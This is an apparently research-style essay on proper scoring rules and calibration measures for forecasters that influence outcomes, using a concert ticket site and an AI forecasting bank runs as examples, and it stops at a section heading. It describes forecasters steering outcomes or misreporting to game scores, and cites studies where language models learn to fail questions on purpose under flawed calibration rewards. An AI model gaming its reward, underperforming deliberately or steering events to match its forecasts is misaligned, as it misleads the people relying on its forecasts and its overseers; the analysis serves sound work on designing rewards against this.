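A forecaster that controls the outcomes can also make the observed frequency match its forecast exactly. The site could publish 80% for each of ten concerts, then hold back or release tickets so that exactly eight sold out. It would score −0.018 every time, but it would have decided which two concerts wouldn't sell out while telling the fans of all ten that the chance was 80%. With two concerts at 50%, it could score −0.25 by making sure that exactly one sold out.

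The reward for mixing events disappears if the forecaster can't choose the mixture. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a similar estimator for medical diagnosis and assumes that cases arrive at random. If each event in a group is an independent draw from a larger population, the expected score depends only on the gap between the forecast and the population's average probability. Giving every event the same forecast then has the same expected score as forecasting honestly.

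An evaluator can also limit the reward by making the groups larger. The variance of a set of probabilities is never more than 0.25, so with 100 events in a group, the gain is at most 0.25/99, or about 0.0025. The evaluator would have to require round numbers and ignore small groups so that the site couldn't split its concerts into pairs. Larger groups reduce the gain from hiding information but still give the forecaster no reason to reveal it. A site that always published the average probability would score as well as one that distinguished the popular concerts from the unpopular ones.

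### Groups chosen by the evaluator

A better remedy is for the evaluator to group the outcomes before seeing any forecasts. The site then states one number for each group and can't improve its score by moving concerts between groups. But it could still gain by filling a quota within a group, so the evaluator must also ensure that the site can't control individual outcomes.

The best groups consist of repeated outcomes of the same event. Mimori and colleagues consider medical images that several experts have classified, sometimes in different ways. A forecast for an image gives the probability that an expert will choose a particular diagnosis, and each expert's choice provides one outcome. The evaluator applies the correction to each image separately and then averages the results. If several images receive the same forecast p, the expected score for a yes-or-no diagnosis is the average of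 (qᵢ − p)², which equals

(q̄ − p)² + Var(qᵢ).

The variance now has a plus sign, so giving unlike images the same forecast makes the score worse. If all experts would say yes to one image and no to another, forecasting 50% for both results in a loss of 0.25 instead of a gain of 0.25.

Mimori and colleagues call the variance term "grouping loss", a name from earlier work on decomposing scores. They tested the correction on simulated images with two or five labels each, using a predictor that always stated the true probability and so had a true error of zero. The corrected estimates were much closer to zero than the uncorrected ones, even with only two labels per image.

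Repeated outcomes are easy to get from language models, which can attempt the same question many times. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked three models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, collected 100 answers to each question, and scored the stated probability against the share of correct answers. With 100 answers, chance adds at most 0.0025 to this score even without a correction.

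That is small compared with the measured differences. On a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's stated probabilities had an average squared error of 0.019. On a difficult set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's had an error of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. These were evaluations, so the models had no chance to learn from the score.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score in training. The model states a confidence p before it starts to reason, and its reward for this is 1 − (p − p̂)², where p̂ is the share of its attempts at the question that succeeded. The reward doesn't subtract the correction, so the model still has a small incentive to make its success or failure certain. With eight attempts, for example, it could gain up to 0.25/8, or about 0.03, by doing so.

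The model also states its confidence after answering and receives a Brier reward for it, based on that answer alone. With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model had 52.5% less calibration error on mathematics problems than the best method in which the model states its confidence only once. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best.

Finlay and colleagues also reward correct answers, to discourage the model from failing on purpose. Removing outcome uncertainty completely would not solve this problem, because a model that failed on purpose and said 0% would have a divergence of zero, the same as one that tried its best and correctly said 80%. The reward for correct answers gives the model that tried a better score.

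Recent experiments suggest that deliberate failure is a real risk when it earns a higher reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) studies several ways of combining rewards for accuracy and confidence. One gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts twice the squared error in the stated confidence. This is equivalent to the Brier score plus a bonus of only half a point for a correct answer, so a model with less than a 50% chance of being right does better by giving up and stating a confidence near zero.

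Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to give up on selected questions under rewards with this flaw. This is less likely under rewards that always increase with the chance of being right. Damani and colleagues had warned of this behavior but had not shown it in a model trained for both accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues didn't test the divergence, under which giving up and trying honestly earn the same reward.

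Developers can also apply the calibration reward only to the part of the response that states the confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train the reasoning and the answer on correctness alone. The calibration reward then doesn't directly reinforce an answer for being easy to predict, but the same network produces both the answer and the stated confidence, so training one may still affect the other.

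On five sets of mathematics problems, this method reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. The model was as accurate as when trained for correctness alone, and 4.3% more accurate than with Damani and colleagues' combined reward. The separation works because the model answers first and states its confidence afterwards. A ticket site can't make this separation, because it influences sales through the forecast itself.

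## Calibration tests on a batch of forecasts

The reader who asked for a "skill-free" score suggested scoring a set of forecasts at once. The unbiased estimator of the divergence does this, but it lets a forecaster improve its score by giving dissimilar events the same forecast. Most calibration tests have a similar weakness, even when the forecaster cannot influence the outcomes. Computer scientists have recently designed tests without this weakness. Under those tests, an influential forecaster has much less to gain from false reports, but it still has a reason to steer outcomes.

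### Expected calibration error

The best-known test in machine learning is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds the absolute gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the forecasts:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₚ / T) × |hₚ − p|.

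Here T is the number of forecasts, nₚ is the number with a stated probability of p, and hₚ is the frequency of the event in that group. In the earlier record of twenty forecasts, the stated probability and the frequency differed by 10 percentage points in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0.1.

An honest forecaster can do very badly on this test. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event's probability is drawn separately at random between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never states the same number twice, so every group contains a single forecast. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, and the gap is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has one large group, in which the event will probably happen about half the time, so the gap will probably be small.

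With 100 events, the honest forecaster's error averages about 0.48 and the other forecaster's about 0.04. Even a forecaster that always said 51% would easily beat the honest one, despite being slightly miscalibrated.

Chance is only part of the reason. For any record, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the expected calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions can then cancel. In the record of twenty, forecasting 50% every time would have reduced the error from 0.1 to zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that the other calibration measures then in use have the same property.

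Evaluators usually put nearby forecasts into the same bin, so that forecasts of 71% and 72% count together. This helps, but not enough, because an honest forecaster still spreads its forecasts over many bins, while one that always says 50% puts them all in one (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*). With ten equally full bins, the honest forecaster's chance error is roughly three times as large.

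In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld described how calibration tests can tempt a forecaster to ignore evidence. Over a short run, the frequency in a large class of events is easier to predict than in the smaller class that the forecaster's evidence picks out. A ticket site that knows which ten of its hundred concerts are popular can therefore look better calibrated by ignoring that knowledge and quoting the overall sell-out rate for every concert. Seidenfeld concluded that a short-run calibration score is improper and encourages hedging. Waiting for a long run doesn't help much, because any forecaster that learns from results and holds consistent beliefs is almost sure it will turn out to be calibrated.

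### An error averaged over two bins

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster that can't influence the outcomes gets its lowest expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score meets this condition, but it isn't a measure of calibration. If each concert has an 80% chance of selling out, a site that forecasts 80% for each one has an expected Brier score of 0.16, however many concerts it forecasts.

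A calibration measure should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as the record grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not shrink to zero.

Hartline and colleagues found a measure with all three properties, the averaged two-bin calibration error. The evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Pick a threshold between 0 and 1.
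2. Put the forecasts below the threshold in one bin and the rest in another.
3. In each bin, add up the gaps between forecast and outcome, pₜ − yₜ, and square the total.
4. Add the two squares and divide by T².
5. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

In the record of twenty forecasts, the ten forecasts of 80% add up to 8 and seven of those events happened, so their total gap is +1. The ten forecasts of 20% add up to 2 and three of those events happened, so their total gap is −1.

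| Threshold | Share of thresholds | Total gap in lower bin | Total gap in upper bin | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or below | 20% | no forecasts | 0 | 0 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 60% | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Above 80% | 20% | 0 | no forecasts | 0 |

The average sum of squares is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Dividing by 20² gives an error of 0.003.

To see why honesty is best, let qₜ be the true probability of event t. The total gap in a bin has an average value of Σ(pₜ − qₜ). If the outcomes are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the total gap is Σqₜ(1 − qₜ). The expected square of any quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. Adding the two bins together therefore gives

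expected error = error against the true probabilities + (1/T²) Σ qₜ(1 − qₜ).

Replacing yₜ with qₜ in the same five steps gives the error against the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero for honest reports. The last term covers all T events wherever the threshold falls, so the forecaster can't reduce it by moving events between bins.

The usual binned errors lack this property because they divide each bin's total by the number of forecasts in it. Chance then adds more error when the forecasts are spread over many small bins, so a forecaster scores better by using fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues show that their proof works for any bins chosen without regard to the outcomes, provided the evaluator squares each bin's total and doesn't divide by bin size.

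This removes the reward for mixing events with different probabilities. Suppose again that ten concerts have an 80% chance of selling out and ten have a 20% chance, and that the site has no influence on the outcomes. Honest forecasts have an expected error of 20 × 0.16 / 400 = 0.008. Forecasts of 50% for all twenty have the same expected error, and forecasts near 50% for mixed pairs have a very slightly higher one.

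The tie shows that honesty isn't always the only best report. Honesty becomes the only best report if the evaluator draws the events at random and the forecaster must decide beforehand what to report for each kind of event. In a random draw of twenty concerts from a population that is half popular and half unpopular, always saying 50% has an expected error of 0.0125, compared with 0.008 for honesty.

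The margin can be very small, though. In the example with 100 events and probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, honest reports have an expected error of 0.0024, compared with 0.0025 for reporting 50% every time. A forecaster that would have to work hard to learn the individual probabilities therefore has almost no reason to do so.

The proof also requires the outcomes to be independent. Suppose two concerts compete for the same fans and exactly one will sell out, with an 80% chance that it is the first. If the site honestly publishes 80% and 20%, its expected error is 0.048. If it publishes 50% for both, the two forecasts add up to the one sell-out that occurs, and the error is always zero.

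### The certainty incentive in a batch

For a calibrated forecaster, the first part of the identity averages to zero, leaving only the last term. Lu and colleagues note that the expected error then equals the expected Brier score divided by the number of forecasts. They consider this an advantage because the measure ranks well-calibrated forecasters by how informative they are.

The test used MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, to sort pictures into 100 classes. The researchers trained it 40 times on different amounts of data, saved versions throughout training and adjusted each version's confidence to improve its calibration. They then compared each version's calibration error with the share of pictures it misclassified. A rank correlation near 1 means the more accurate versions also had lower calibration errors.

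| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual error, most likely class only | 0.972 | −0.009 | −0.277 |
| Truthful error, most likely class only | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.272 |
| Truthful error, averaged over all classes | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.884 |

With the usual calibration error, better classifiers looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. The truthful error averaged over all classes ranked the classifiers in much the same order regardless of the number of bins. Rankings by the truthful error for the most likely class varied more, and with five bins that error was only weakly related to accuracy.

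A forecaster who can influence events can also reduce the last term by making those events more certain, whereas a classifier can't change what is in a picture.

The calculations for the ticket site and the banks from here on are new. Suppose the site forecasts T concerts, each with a fixed point of 80% and an influence strength of 0.25, and publishes the same number p for all of them. All the forecasts then fall into one bin whatever the threshold. The expected error is the same as for the squared calibration gap without its correction for chance:

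(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/T.

Outcome uncertainty has a weight of only 1/T, so the site's best forecast for 100 concerts is about 80.1%, compared with 95% under the Brier score. Exaggerating lowers its expected error only from 0.001600 to 0.001599. Chance makes the error of a single batch vary by more than two thousand times that reduction, so a forecaster that learns by trial and error would probably never detect the gain.

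Stronger influence also does less damage. With 100 concerts in a batch, the site publishes 100% only when the influence strength is above about 0.86, up from about 0.29.

The calculation leaves out several things the site could do, at least one of which would reduce its expected error more than publishing 80.1% for every concert. Publishing 80% for 99 concerts and 95% for the other would reduce it by 1.13 millionths instead of 1.00. The measure limits the total exaggeration in the batch to about 15 percentage points, but the site can put all of it into a single forecast. The calculation also leaves out concerts with different fixed points, concerts whose outcomes depend on one another, and ways of affecting sales other than the published number.

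The small weight doesn't help in the bank example. If an AI forecasts runs at 100 unrelated banks of this kind, the honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% have expected errors of 0.0009, 0.0024 and 0.0009. These are the earlier Brier scores divided by 100, so the AI's preferences are the same as before.

Lu and colleagues found a related problem where forecasts don't influence outcomes. Many evaluations of classifiers check only the confidence in the most likely class, so the forecaster's report determines which event the evaluator scores. Suppose there are ten possible classes, and a picture has a 50% chance of showing a cat, a 40% chance of a dog and a 10% chance of a fox. An honest forecaster names the cat with 50% confidence, which contributes an outcome uncertainty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives every class 10%, and the evaluator's rule for ties selects the fox, the stated confidence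 is still correct, but the outcome uncertainty is only 0.09 because the answer is wrong 90% of the time.

The remedy is to add to the loss the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of forecasts. When the confidence r is correct, each answer then contributes 1 − r², so the forecaster does best by naming the likeliest class. This is the same bonus of one point per correct answer that stopped language models from gaining by failing on purpose.

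### Forecasts made in sequence

The batch results assume that the forecaster states all its probabilities before it sees any outcomes. Most forecasters publish one forecast at a time, and they can use later forecasts to offset earlier calibration errors.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three blocks of events. Those in the first block are fair coin flips, those in the second certainly won't happen, and those in the third certainly will. An honest forecaster gives each event a probability of 50% in the first block, 0% in the second and 100% in the third.

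Suppose each block has 100 events and 56 of the coins land heads. The honest forecaster's expected calibration error for the whole record is 0.02, all from bad luck with the coins. A dishonest forecaster also says 50% for the coins, but then says 50% for twelve of the events it knows won't happen. Its 50% forecasts now cover 112 events, of which 56 happened, so its calibration error is zero.

Qiao and Zhao (2025) write in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that a forecaster may announce a 50% chance of rain while knowing it will rain.

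The example adapts one from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* by Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), who first defined truthfulness for such measures. They found that all the existing measures they examined, except the proper scores, left a large gap between the honest forecaster's error and the lowest achievable error. The proper scores were truthful but not complete. They also prove that, for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a forecaster can greatly reduce one widely used measure, the smooth calibration error, by misreporting.

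The averaged two-bin error has the same weakness when forecasts come in sequence. For example, a forecaster might predict a fair coin flip and then an event that is certain to happen. Honest forecasts of 50% and 100% give an error of 0.0625 whichever way the coin lands. But if it lands tails, the forecaster can say 50% for the certain event too, and the two gaps cancel to give an error of zero. Misreporting only after tails halves the expected error.

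Gokul and colleagues prove that if a calibration measure is complete and sound, then for long enough records there are independent events for which some dishonest strategy scores better than honest forecasting.

Under a calibration measure that ignores the order of forecasts, a forecaster can lower its expected error by misreporting. Suppose n coin flips are followed by n events that are certain to happen, and the forecaster gives each coin a 50% chance of heads. If every coin lands tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance when n is ten, an honest record contains n forecasts of 50% with no hits and looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster that kept saying 50% for the certain events would have n misses and n hits, which looks perfect. It can report honestly in every other case, so its expected error is lower than that of a forecaster that is always honest.

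For measures that do take account of order, the argument starts with a calibrated record in which every forecast is 50% and half the events happen. The forecasts for the events that happened are then changed to 100%, one at a time. The remaining 50% forecasts cover only events that didn't happen, so the final record is miscalibrated. A complete and sound measure must give it a higher expected error than the original, so at least one of the changes raises the error. Where that happens, after some possible history, a forecaster facing an event that is certain to happen does better by saying 50% than 100%.

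The necessary gain can be tiny because it may depend on a very unlikely history. With twenty forecasts, the proof guarantees a gain of only about one five-millionth of the difference between the two records' expected errors. A measure could therefore still make honesty very nearly the best strategy.

Haghtalab and colleagues built a calibration test that scores random selections from the record. Each forecast has an even chance of being in a selection, and the score is the average over all selections. A forecaster can no longer tell which past errors it needs to cancel. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the best achievable.

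Gokul and colleagues come even closer to making honesty the best strategy. They take the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, count any negative result as zero, and add the Brier score with a small weight. An honest forecaster will almost always stay within the allowance, so it has almost no measured calibration error to reduce by misreporting. As the number of forecasts grows, the ratio of its expected error to the lowest achievable approaches 1 extremely fast.

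This construction gives an influential forecaster more room to exaggerate than the two-bin error does. Miscalibration within the allowance isn't penalized, so only the Brier score matters there, and it rewards certainty. With a million forecasts, one version of the construction has an allowance of about 0.03. If the ticket site publishes the same number for every concert, it scores best at about 84%, which nearly uses up the allowance. Under the two-bin error with the same number of forecasts, it would publish almost exactly 80%.

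Evaluators may also want a low error to guarantee that people who acted on the forecasts would have done little better by relying on the event's overall frequency. Qiao and Zhao prove that a complete measure with this guarantee can't be even approximately truthful in every case. A tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect on the error because it can change a decision, as when someone takes an umbrella at 51% but not at 49%. The conflict mostly disappears if the events' probabilities vary a little at random, and Qiao and Zhao construct an approximately truthful measure with the guarantee for that case.

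A forecaster can also achieve low calibration error without knowing anything about the events, so a good result on a calibration test is weak evidence of knowledge. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run even if an opponent chooses each outcome after studying all the earlier forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for their own measure.

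### Repairing the record by steering

A forecaster that can influence outcomes can improve its calibration record by changing them instead of its forecasts. Suppose the ticket site has given each of 100 concerts a 70% chance of selling out, and only 60 have sold out. It plans to publish the same forecast for another 50. If it leaves those concerts alone and 35 sell out, 63% of all 150 concerts will have sold out. If it makes 45 of them sell out, perhaps by releasing fewer tickets, the total will be 105 out of 150, which matches the 70% forecast.

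In that case the site makes sell-outs more likely, but it aims for a quota rather than certainty. If 80 of the first 100 concerts had sold out, it would need only 25 sell-outs from the next 50 to reach 70% overall. It would then have to lower the chance of a sell-out at those concerts from 70% to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. The Brier score would discourage this, because the expected score on those 50 forecasts would worsen from 0.21 to 0.29, but a calibration test would reward it. The site's readers would see forecasts of 70% and a record that seemed to confirm them, although the true chance for the later concerts was 50%.

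Requiring all the forecasts in advance stops the site from using later forecasts to offset earlier errors, but it could still steer outcomes to fill a quota exactly, as it could under the divergence estimator. If it forecast 80% for each of 100 concerts, it could make the event happen at exactly 80 of them. Its two-bin error would then always be zero, while an honest site without influence would have an expected error of 0.0016. The identity doesn't rule this out because it requires independent outcomes, and the site chooses later outcomes in response to earlier ones.

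Scoring random selections makes this less rewarding. Even if exactly 70% of the concerts in the whole record sold out, the share in a random half would usually differ somewhat from 70%, so filling the quota would reduce the typical gap in such a selection by only about 30%. An evaluator could also examine each period separately. In the first case above, the gap was 10 percentage points over the first 100 concerts and 20 over the next 50, in opposite directions. A site that expected this check could fill a quota within each period.

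When forecasts concern rare disasters, meeting a calibration quota can require a disaster. Suppose an AI has published a 10% chance of a run for each of ten banks, and nine of them have come through safely. The expected calibration error will be 0.1 if the tenth bank does too, but zero if it has a run, because one bank in ten will then have had one. Under the Brier score, that run would raise the AI's penalty on its last forecast from 0.01 to 0.81.

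## Adding a small reward for informative forecasts

In a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator rewards only calibration, the forecaster has no reason to look at a weather map.

Calibration checks can miss the same fault in more detailed forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 observations, each from a bell curve whose center moved at random between observations. One forecaster knew the center every time, while another ignored it and always issued the same, wider curve. Both passed a common check of whether the observations are spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecast curves, as they should be if the forecasts are right.

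Repeated observations of each event would expose such a forecaster, but they are rarely available, so the evaluator has to reward informative forecasts separately. The Brier score does this, but it also rewards steering. Adding it with a small weight might make forecasts informative enough without encouraging much steering. The calculations below are new unless a source is named.

### What information is worth

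Under a proper score, an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability q expects to earn G(q), where G is the convex curve behind the score. New information replaces q with a higher or lower belief. Its value is the expected rise in G:

value of information = average of G(new belief) − G(old belief).

This is never negative, because G is convex. For the Brier score, it equals the variance of the new beliefs.

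In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) use this to study a forecaster who can buy information. The forecaster must predict tomorrow's flip of a coin whose bias could be anything, and can flip the coin today at a fixed cost per flip. They prove that one more flip always raises the expected reward under a strictly proper score, so the forecaster only has to decide whether the increase covers the cost. Under the Brier score, the first flip moves the forecast from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3 and raises the expected reward by 0.028, and the second raises it by half as much.

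Suppose a weather map lets the rain forecaster change each day's 50% forecast to either 90% or 10%. The map then reduces the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16 per forecast.

Now suppose the forecaster has no map but can partly control the weather. Each day it tosses a coin, raises the chance of rain to 90% or lowers it to 10% depending on the result, and publishes that chance as its forecast. Its expected loss is also 0.09. In 100 days, either forecaster would typically have about 50 forecasts of 90%, with rain on about 45 of those days, and about 50 forecasts of 10%, with rain on about 5. Each possible record is as likely with one forecaster as with the other. So no score or statistical test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can reward learning more, on average, than steering.

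Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, separate a forecaster's loss into the loss its forecasts would have had if outcomes had stayed as they were and the change in loss that comes from moving the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Loss if outcomes had not moved | Change from steering | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the map | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Controls the weather | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.09 |

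The evaluator sees only the total. To calculate the other columns, it would need to know what the weather would have been without the forecaster's influence.

In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) describe how an internet platform could exploit this. Platforms sell predictions of what their users will do, and they can nudge users toward the predicted behavior. In one hypothetical case, the maker of a stress-reduction app buys predictions of which users face a mental health risk. The platform could reduce its prediction error by making the high-risk predictions come true, which is the opposite of what the app maker wants.

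### Mixing calibration with the Brier score

To pay for some information, the evaluator can average two losses, giving the Brier score a weight of w and the estimated calibration error the rest. The expected loss is then

(1 − w)(p − q)² + w[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)² + w q(1 − q).

The weight w now sets both the reward for the weather map and the ticket site's incentive to exaggerate.

| Weight w | Published forecast for the concert | True probability | Site's gain from exaggerating | Value of the weather map |
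|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 83.75% | 0.0113 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.0026 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 81.3% | 80.3% | 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Reducing w from 1 to 0.1 makes the map worth a tenth as much but exaggeration worth less than a hundredth as much, because with a smaller weight the site exaggerates less and gains less from each point it exaggerates.

The evaluator can then make the whole payment larger, since Neyman and colleagues note that doubling a proper score strengthens the incentive to gather information. If w is 0.1 and the evaluator multiplies every payment by ten, the map is worth 0.16 again, while the site still publishes 81.3% and gains only 0.001 by exaggerating. The drawback is that larger payments are noisier. With ten outcomes per forecast, the calibration part of the payment for an honest forecast of 80% would have a standard deviation of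 about 0.2, which is more than the 0.16 the map is worth.

The larger payment also restores the full reward of 0.16 for controlling the weather. A small w therefore reduces the false reporting that comes with a given reward for information, but it does not reduce the steering. In the bank example, any positive weight makes the AI prefer honest forecasts of 10% and 90% to an honest 60%.

The weight w on the Brier part also has to be large enough to offset the calibration estimator's reward for giving unlike events the same forecast. If V is the variance of the true probabilities in a group of n events, a forecaster who does this gains (1 − w)V/(n − 1) on the calibration part and loses wV on the Brier part, so the total score improves whenever w is below 1/n. A weight of 0.1 therefore removes the incentive only in groups of more than ten, and the site could still raise its score by pairing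 popular concerts with unpopular ones and giving both the same forecast.

Gokul and colleagues also add a squared-error term to a calibration measure, but the term's weight and its reward for informative forecasts both shrink toward zero as the forecast record grows.

### How small the weight can be

The 2026 paper *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* explains that a forecaster who can either buy information or do without it will buy it if it costs less than the "acquisition incentive", which is how much having the information raises the value of the payment to the forecaster. For the weather map, this is 0.16w if the forecaster doesn't mind risk. A map that costs the equivalent of 0.01 per forecast therefore requires a weight w above 0.06, and one that costs 0.03 requires a weight above 0.19.

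Reducing the weight does less damage when information comes in small pieces. Suppose the forecaster gives up 0.0005 of reward for each coin flip it observes, and the flips come out about half heads. It would stop after 20 flips under the full Brier score and after 5 with a weight of 0.1. The lower weight cuts the reward for each flip by 90%, but the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of the coin's bias grows by only about two-thirds, because the later flips add little information.

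A small weight can also discourage a forecaster from using imperfect information. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) gives the example of a quantity that is the sum of two independent random parts, each with a variance of 1. The forecaster measures the first part with some error and publishes the measurement as its forecast. This forecast is informative but miscalibrated, because it doesn't allow for the error. Pohle's formulas imply that publishing the measurement scores better than ignoring it if the variance of the error is below √w, where w is the weight. That limit is 1 for ordinary squared error (w = 1) but 0.32 for w = 0.1. A forecaster that knows how unreliable its measurements are can solve the problem by moving its forecasts toward the average.

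The weight must also be smaller when the forecaster has more influence. At an influence strength of 0.6, a weight of 0.1 leads the ticket site to publish 94.5%, when the true chance is 88.7%. A weight of 0.01 lowers the forecast to 81.2%, but the weather map is then worth only 0.0016.

An evaluator might therefore want to measure influence before choosing w. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its predictions. They prove that steering can improve the firm's loss by at most a fixed multiple of this power. The limit is loose, allowing a gain of 0.8 for the concert when the actual gain under the Brier score is 0.011. They also propose estimating a platform's power from experiments that reorder the items it displays. This gives a lower bound on the platform's power,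 but a cautious evaluator needs an upper bound.

Boeken and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator can calculate a safe weight. A decision-maker chooses whichever of two actions has the better forecast. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%, as in their simulations. Under the Brier score, the forecaster gains by misreporting so that the decision-maker chooses B.

Their remedy rewards the forecaster mainly for the decision-maker's success. The forecaster then wants A chosen, but it could still exaggerate A's chances without losing any reward. Adding a small, strictly proper score makes exaggeration lower its expected reward. If the maximum score is less than the difference in value between the actions, the forecaster can't gain by recommending the worse one. Here the difference is 0.25. With one point for success and a Brier reward of at most 0.2, the honest forecaster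 expects 0.65 and the misleading one 0.41. The evaluator must know a lower limit on the difference in advance and be able to specify which results it wants.

### Scores that pay more for effort

Other scores can reward information more than the Brier score does without a larger maximum penalty. According to *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), the Brier and logarithmic scores each give the strongest incentive to gather information in some settings. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that V-shaped scores are close to the best when the forecaster chooses only whether to make an effort. For these scores, the curve G consists of two straight lines that meet at the forecast someone would give without effort, so the forecaster is effectively betting on which side of that forecast the truth lies. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) extends this to forecasters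 who learn over time and finds that V-shaped scores are best only in some cases.

For the rain forecaster, a V-shaped score could add a one-point loss whenever the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. The expected loss is 0.5 without the map and 0.1 with it, so the map improves the expected score by 0.4 instead of 0.16. But controlling the weather would also improve it by 0.4, and the forecaster would have no more reason to be precise than under Taggart and Loveday's yes-or-no score.

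An evaluator that rewards calibration separately can choose the score for information to suit the decisions it cares about. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that when calibration error is small under the Brier score, it is also small under every other proper score whose penalties are bounded. But a forecaster can reduce the loss that remains after correcting calibration, which reflects how informative the forecasts are, under one score while increasing it under another.

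### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues deal differently with the forecaster who always issues the same wide curve. They recommend "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. In their simulation, this favors the forecaster who knew the center, whose curve had a variance of 1, compared with 2 for the wide curve. They used the approach to rank wind speed forecasts at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, where the forecasts had no effect on the wind.

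Rewarding an influential forecaster for sharpness brings back the incentive to make outcomes more certain. Pohle shows that, among calibrated forecasts, maximizing sharpness is the same as minimizing a proper loss. For a yes-or-no event, a calibrated forecast has p = q, so its spread, p(1 − p), equals the outcome uncertainty, q(1 − q). The forecaster can therefore sharpen a calibrated forecast only by making the outcome more certain.

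The calibration requirement limits false reports. The concert has only one calibrated forecast, 80%, so a site that had to be exactly calibrated would publish 80% however large the reward for sharpness. In the bank example, three forecasts meet the requirement, and the AI would choose 10% or 90% because they are the sharpest. With real records, the evaluator has to allow some error. If it allowed a gap of three percentage points, the ticket site would publish 84%, which would make the true chance 81%.

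The evaluator shouldn't simply add a reward for sharp forecasts to the calibration reward. If p(1 − p) replaced q(1 − q) in the mixed loss, with a weight of 0.1, even a forecaster without influence would exaggerate, publishing 83.3% for an event it believed had an 80% chance. The Brier score avoids this because it rewards a confident forecast only when the outcome matches it.

### Learning in one mode and publishing in another

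The reader who asked for a "skill-free" score in a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggested using two modes. The evaluator could reward skill with the full Brier score in an observation mode, where nobody acts on the forecasts, and reward only honesty in a publication mode. The ticket site could practice on concerts without showing its forecasts to fans, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating them.

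However, the site would be learning about concerts without published forecasts. Suppose such a concert has a 70% chance of selling out. If the site publishes 70%, fans respond and the true chance rises to 77.5%. The site has to learn how fans react in the publication mode, where its forecasts affect the outcome.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar problem, in which a model learns from a sample of people and then makes predictions for a larger population that reacts to them. In its example of German job centers, people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed get training that helps them find work sooner. The guarantee on the model's accuracy weakens as the predictions send more people to training. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The paper also shows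 that retraining on data already affected by predictions can improve the guarantee, which suggests that observation alone may not be enough.

A reward for calibration alone also gives the site no reason to publish what it has learned. With an AI system, the developer could stop training before publication and hope that the system keeps making informative forecasts, but a human forecaster would keep responding to the payment.

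Published forecasts also must not affect the events scored in the observation mode. If the site's published forecasts this month make next month's practice concerts more predictable, the Brier score in that mode rewards the site for its influence. The evaluator can prevent this by using only practice events that ended before the site published anything.

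## Proper scores redesigned for an influential forecaster

A smaller weight on the Brier score reduces false reporting, but it also reduces the reward for information. An evaluator could instead switch to a different proper score. The convex curve G of a strictly proper score cannot be flat, but the evaluator can choose where it is steep and how sharply it bends. Some curves penalize false reports so heavily that the forecaster stays close to the truth. Others let the forecaster gain from steering events only if it steers them towards outcomes the evaluator wants. The worked examples below are new except where a source is given.

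### Exponential scores for yes-or-no events

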